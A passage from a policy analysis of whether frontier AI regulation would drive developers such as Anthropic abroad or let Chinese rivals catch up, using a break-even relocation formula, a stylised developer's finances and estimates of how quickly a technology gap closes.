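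The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned for users worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

During the suspension, the European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, went further and wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, proposing that they explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, market access, capital and suitable values. According to Reuters'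 *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*, he didn't explain how the EU could do this, and Anthropic did not immediately respond. The United States lifted the controls two days after the letter became public.

Moving to Vienna would not have solved the problem anyway. The order applied by nationality, so a British researcher lost access in San Francisco as well as in London. To run Fable from Austria, Anthropic would have had to let Austrian staff and customers use it, which the order prohibited. A company that had already left, with its models and data centres abroad, would have been harder to restrict. But such a move would take years, and the suspension lasted less than three weeks.

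Anthropic chose to negotiate. Its representative told a European Parliament hearing on 14 July that the company would keep cooperating with the US government on a predictable framework for customers and governments worldwide (White, *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*). The committee had invited Anthropic's policy chief, but the company sent a member of its technical staff instead. Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak concluded that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

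### What Anthropic moved

Anthropic is not known to have moved anything out of the United States because of either dispute. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for a planned stock market listing, describes a Delaware corporation with its main offices in San Francisco. The company applied to list on Nasdaq, an American exchange.

Anthropic did take the danger seriously. Its prospectus warned investors that government actions and attitudes towards the company could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

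The company may have stayed partly because of its contracts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, almost six times the $141 billion it had raised from investors. A company that left the country would still owe this money, and any chips it rented in American data centres would remain under American control.

### Which parts of a company move first

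The table compares the restrictions that took effect. None of them is known to have caused a company to move existing compute to another country.

| | Product | Legal seat | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Italian order (2023) | Withdrawn from Italy for four weeks | Stayed | Stayed |
| OpenAI, EU AI Act (from 2025) | Still on sale | Stayed | Stayed, with new European offices |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, SB 53 (2026) | Still on sale | Stayed | Stayed |
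| Manus, American investment rules (2025) | Still on sale outside China | Moved to Singapore | About a third of the Chinese staff moved |
| Anthropic, Pentagon designation (2026) | Restricted for military suppliers | Stayed | Stayed, with more office space in London |
| Anthropic, access order (2026) | Withdrawn from everyone for 19 days | Stayed | Stayed |

Companies first change where they offer a product, because they can do so within hours and reverse it just as easily. A young company can change its legal seat within months, as Manus did, and many token sellers may have moved little else. Staff move more slowly, and a large developer tends to hire at a foreign office rather than transfer existing staff, much as American multinationals did when the government refused them visas. The core research team and main data centres are the last things a developer would move, and no frontier developer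 has yet moved either abroad to escape a restriction.

Most of these restrictions gave developers little reason to relocate. Moving abroad would not have freed OpenAI from the Italian order or the AI Act, and complying with SB 53 costs little compared with a frontier developer's other expenses. No Western government has yet imposed a costly limit on training that a developer could escape by leaving, so these cases can't show how a company would react to one.

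The sample is also very small. Leaving out Manus, the table has five restrictions on frontier developers, and none led to a move abroad. Even if each restriction had a 45% chance of leading to a move, there would be no moves in five independent cases about 5% of the time. Five cases therefore can't rule out a risk nearly that high, and these aren't even independent, because they involve only two companies.

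## Estimating how far a given rule would shift frontier development

No government restriction so far has given a frontier developer much reason to leave. Anyone judging a stricter rule therefore has to estimate its effect, and some of the inputs will be guesses. Relocation and leakage need separate estimates, because a developer that stays can still lose ground to foreign rivals.

### A condition for relocation

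A company gains by moving abroad only if the move saves more than it costs. Let B be the yearly burden of the rule, s the share of that burden that moving removes, and T the number of years the company looks ahead. Moving saves s × B × T. Against this, the company pays a one-off cost, C, and gives up its location advantage, L, which is what it would lose each year by working somewhere else. It gains only if

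s × B × T > C + L × T

Dividing both sides by s × T gives the break-even burden, above which moving pays:

B = (C ÷ T + L) ÷ s

If moving removes the whole burden, s is 1. If it removes only a tenth, s is 0.1, and the burden has to be ten times as heavy before the company gains from moving.

Under a market-access rule, s is near zero because moving ends none of the company's duties. The company could escape them by giving up the market, but it could do that without paying to move. Such a rule is therefore almost never a reason to relocate.

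T depends on how long the developer expects the rule to last and to differ from the rules elsewhere. If it expects its new host country to copy the rule in two years, it has only two years to recover the cost of moving.

### A stylised American developer

Anthropic's finances are a useful guide because it has had to publish them for its planned stock market listing. It filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the three months to September. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $9.9 billion of the expenses, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra.

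Four such quarters give a stylised developer with yearly revenue of $68 billion and expenses of $70 billion, including $40 billion for compute. The other inputs are assumptions:

- T is five years.
- L is $7 billion a year, or 10% of expenses. This is slightly less than the 12% productivity gain that Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti found in American counties that won a large factory.
- C is $25 billion. Of this, $20 billion pays for half a year of duplicate compute, and $5 billion for moving and replacing staff.

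With these inputs, moving has to save more than $12 billion a year, or about 18% of revenue, to be worthwhile. The assumed cost of moving is deliberately low, which makes relocation look more attractive than it probably is. Replacing a leading developer's compute in Europe would take roughly three to five years, not six months. The assumed cost also excludes existing contracts, under which Anthropic owes $69.8 billion within 12 months, according to Sacra.

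The threshold rises with a company's spending. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion. With the same proportions, the threshold for a company of that size would be about $6 billion a year.

The table applies the condition to the larger developer under three rules. For rules that mostly follow the product or the chips, s is 0.1 rather than zero because a government may struggle to enforce some duties against a company with no staff in its territory.

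| Rule | Yearly burden (B) | Share removed by moving (s) | Yearly saving from moving | Does it exceed $12 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | $0.05 billion | 0.1 | $0.005 billion | No |
| Six-week testing of every model sold in the US | $5.7 billion | 0.1 | $0.6 billion | No |
| Six-week testing of models developed in the US only | $5.7 billion | 1 | $5.7 billion | No |
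| Cap on training runs in the US only | $13.6 billion | 1 | $13.6 billion | Yes |
| The same cap, also attached to chip exports | $13.6 billion | 0.1 | $1.4 billion | No |

### Disclosure and incident reporting

The closest published estimates of compliance costs are for similar rules, not for SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes California's official estimate for rules that make businesses assess the risks of processing personal information. Officials priced staff time at $56.40 an hour, a blend of wages for office workers, compliance officers and lawyers, and put the total first-year cost for affected businesses at $89 million to $354 million. They expected later assessments to cost 15% to 30% of the first-year average of $207 million.

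A frontier developer pays its experts far more than $56.40 an hour, so the example assumes a team of 100 people who cost $500,000 each, or $50 million a year. Even if one developer had to pay the whole $354 million, that would be about 0.5% of its revenue.

Percentages from smaller projects can make the burden look much heavier. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or as much as 17% of development costs. The estimate in euros is a better guide than the percentage, because a developer that uses 1,000 times as much compute doesn't have to write 1,000 times as many reports. If both estimates describe the same project, that project cost only about €2.4 million to develop, while the stylised developer has $70 billion of expenses. Applying the 17% to those expenses would give $11.9 billion, almost exactly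 the break-even figure.

The details of the state laws matter more for future costs than for present ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. A developer may need staff on call to meet this deadline, but not many. The law also lets regulators write detailed rules, so the burden could grow without another vote by lawmakers.

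The government bears some of the expense. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, will spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents. Those reports come from many industries, so a register of frontier AI incidents should cost much less.

A rule that required developers to act on what they found could be far more expensive. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If the stylised developer cut off all such customers, it would lose $3.4 billion to $4.8 billion in sales a year, though under a market-access rule, moving wouldn't let it keep those sales.

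### Outside testing that delays each release by six weeks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside experts test a developer's systems and verify its safety claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The example assumes this work costs $200 million a year. That figure isn't a published price, but it hardly affects the result because the delay costs much more than the testing.

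Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, which is about 20% every six weeks at a steady pace. If all this growth came from new models, releasing each one six weeks late would put the developer's revenue six weeks behind. Its revenue would then be about 16% lower than without the delay, a loss of $11 billion a year. The developer would also avoid the cost of serving those customers, so the example assumes that half of the lost revenue would have been profit. Including the fee for testing, the total cost to the developer would be about $5.7 billion.

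This figure is probably too high for most years. If revenue grew by 50% a year instead of 47% a quarter, the same delay would cost the developer only about $1.8 billion, including the testing. Customers also have less reason to switch if the rule delays every leading American model by the same six weeks.

A longer delay could change whether moving is worthwhile. If testing took three months and revenue kept growing at the third-quarter pace, the burden would rise to about $11 billion. If the rule applied only to models developed in the United States, avoiding that burden could nearly cover a developer's cost of moving.

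### A cap on training runs

A cap on the size of training runs costs a developer almost nothing to obey at first, and even saves it money on chips, but it becomes a burden when rivals without a cap train larger models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives estimates of $2.1 million for the training run of OpenAI's GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4, about 20 times as much. If later training runs grew at a similar rate, a cap set at the size of the largest existing run would rule out the next generation of models. Developers could still improve their models with better methods.

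Suppose foreign rivals overtake the capped developer after one year, and it then loses half its revenue in each of the next four. The average loss over the five years is 40% of revenue, or $27 billion a year. If half of that would have been profit, the burden is $13.6 billion a year, enough to make moving worthwhile. Moving breaks even at an average loss of 35% of revenue.

If the cap covered only data centres, the developer could avoid it by renting foreign chips for its largest training runs. If this cost $5 billion to set up and $1 billion a year afterwards, the threshold would fall from $12 billion to $2 billion. The cap would therefore push training runs abroad long before researchers. Attaching the cap to chip exports as well would prevent most training runs from moving.

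### How quickly a rival would catch up

Leakage depends on how fast home developers progress relative to foreign rivals. Suppose a foreign rival is g months behind and a rule slows home developers by a fraction f. Each month, the rival makes a month of progress while home developers make 1 − f of a month, so the gap shrinks by f months and closes after g ÷ f months.

This assumes nothing slows the rival. But Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so they might slow down too if American progress slowed. If the rival slows by a fraction r, the gap closes in g ÷ (f − r) months. The table uses the current Chinese lag of four to nine months.

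| Slowdown of home developers (f) | Time to close the gap if the rival keeps its pace | If the rival slows half as much (r = f ÷ 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 to 90 months | 80 to 180 months |
| 0.5 | 8 to 18 months | 16 to 36 months |
| 1 | 4 to 9 months | 8 to 18 months |

If the rival slowed as much as the leader, the gap would never close. The last part of the gap could also take longer to close than the table suggests, because a rival that has nearly caught up has little left to copy and must make more of its own discoveries.

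A fixed delay has a different effect from a slower pace. If testing holds back every release by six weeks but the developer's research continues as before, China's lag, measured by release date, shrinks once by about 1.4 months and then stays the same. A lag of four to nine months would become 2.6 to 7.6 months.

The formula also assumes that both sides were progressing at the same speed before the rule, which may no longer be true. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's guess that AI's contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

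If American developers move twice as fast as Chinese ones, a rule that halves American speed brings them down to the Chinese pace. The gap then stops growing but doesn't shrink. If Chinese developers also speed up by using AI in research, the table applies again. METR's estimate covers a single company and ranges from 1.3 to three times the old pace, so it only weakly supports the assumption that the American lead will grow.

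### What voluntary delays suggest

Anthropic's recent decision to delay training its next model gives some evidence of how much delay a leading developer will accept. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the delay on 30 November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The delay affected pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and lasted at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. No incident had prompted the decision.

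Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that measure, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it gave up far less. The group's model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low.

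Anthropic stopped one training run for six weeks, but its researchers kept working on better methods, which they can use when training resumes. If the forecasters are right, a pause like this sets progress back by only 5% to 7% of the pause's length. A rule that delayed training but left research alone would then shift very little development elsewhere.

The effect is much larger if developers can't use a new model for research. Anthropic will try this on a small scale by waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day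 wait by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because each generation of models helps build the next, so the delays add up. It isn't longer still because researchers can use the previous model while they wait.

These forecasts come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other. They suggest that anyone estimating leakage should ask whether a rule delays sales, training or the use of AI in research. Only the last would slow development for much longer than the delay itself.

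OpenAI's case involves a release rather than training. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited a few weeks longer for a new flagship. The new model came first in Kan and colleagues' test of professional tasks. OpenAI may have lost some sales to Anthropic or Google, but the delay clearly did not end the United States' lead.

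A mandatory delay would probably hurt a company more than the evidence from voluntary delays suggests. A company that delays voluntarily can choose a time when it has other work to do, and can end the delay if a rival gets too close. In early December, Anthropic's pause was also too recent for anyone to know whether the company would lose customers.

A short delay may also do little for safety. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants developers to stop altogether. A rule meant to gain time will achieve little if it hardly slows American developers, but even a short delay could be worthwhile if the purpose is to find dangerous flaws or prevent theft.

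### Would any slowdown hand the lead to China?

The argument that a small delay to American developers would matter is that they are only months ahead, Chinese developers will not stop if Americans do, and the first country to build much more powerful AI could gain a lasting military and economic advantage. A small delay might therefore decide which country gets there first, particularly once AI does most AI research and a few months bring far more progress than they do now.

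Some supporters of slowing down accept much of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for binding limits on development but describes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

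Lifland agrees that the American lead is too short for the slowdown he wants, which would last many years. But he would pause research at once, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown that covers both countries. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

Under the leakage formula, a complete American stop would erase the US lead over China in four to nine months if China kept its pace. A 10% slowdown would take more than three years to do so, even with the shortest estimate of the lag. The claim that any slowdown would erase the lead is therefore too broad. It is plausible for a long pause or a strict cap on training, but very weak for reporting duties that don't slow research.

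Supporters of export controls reply that the United States can slow China too. If chip controls slow Chinese developers by 10%, a safety rule could slow American developers by the same amount without narrowing the gap. This is one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to keep the controls. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

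It is uncertain how much export controls slow China, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. That gap is consistent with about $3 billion of chips being smuggled. A government shouldn't count on export controls to offset a strict domestic rule until it has better evidence of their effect.

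Matching rules abroad would solve the problem more directly. If China slowed its developers as much as the United States slowed its own, r would equal f and the gap would stay the same. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes international institutions modelled on the nuclear inspection agency and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. But each country would have to trust the inspections, and in late 2026 the two had only a hotline for reporting AI incidents and promises of more talks. China's existing rules exempt research, so they are not a matching limit on training.

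The third reply is that accidents also delay development. Suppose a serious accident would lead the government to halt development for a year. A rule that set developers back six weeks each year would save as much time as it took if it cut the yearly chance of such an accident by 12 percentage points. That is a large reduction for one rule to achieve, but a smaller one could still justify the rule because the accident could do other harm. It could kill people, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance, according to Sacra.

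The risk of theft strengthens this reply. If Chinese agents stole the best American model's files, they could erase a four-to-nine-month lead in a day. A six-week delay that prevented the theft would protect far more of the lead than it used up. A delay spent on paperwork would offer no such protection, so a rule's value to national security depends on what developers do with the time.

### The assumptions that matter most

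For relocation, the result depends most on s, the share of the burden that moving removes. If s is 1, the break-even burden for the stylised developer is $12 billion a year. Doubling the one-off cost of moving raises it to $17 billion, and doubling the location advantage raises it to $19 billion. Reducing s to 0.1 raises it to $120 billion, more than the developer's revenue. A lawmaker who wants to prevent relocation should therefore pay more attention to what triggers the rule than to small savings in compliance costs.

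The leakage forecast depends most on f − r, the American slowdown minus the Chinese one. Using the high estimate of China's lag instead of the low one only slightly more than doubles the time it takes to close the gap. If a rule slows American developers by half and China keeps its pace, the gap closes in 8 to 18 months. If China also slows, by 40%, the gap closes in 40 to 90 months. Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on American progress, so forecasts of leakage are much less reliable than forecasts of relocation.

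Several developments would show that these estimates are wrong:

- A developer covered by a new rule signs most of its new compute contracts abroad within a year, while similar developers outside the rule don't. Moving would then be cheaper than the example assumes.
- A developer transfers a core research team to another country, rather than hiring more people at a foreign office. This would suggest that the location advantage is smaller than $7 billion a year.
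- Company accounts show that disclosure and incident reporting cost $1 billion a year or more, 20 times the assumed figure.
- American progress slows and Chinese progress doesn't. That would mean Chinese developers depend little on American models, and r is close to zero.
- China's lag keeps shrinking after a fixed testing delay has had its one-off effect, even when measured by the dates on which developers finish their models. The rule would then be slowing research as well as sales.
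- A developer stays under a costly training cap that it could escape by leaving. In that case, the example would exaggerate the risk of relocation.
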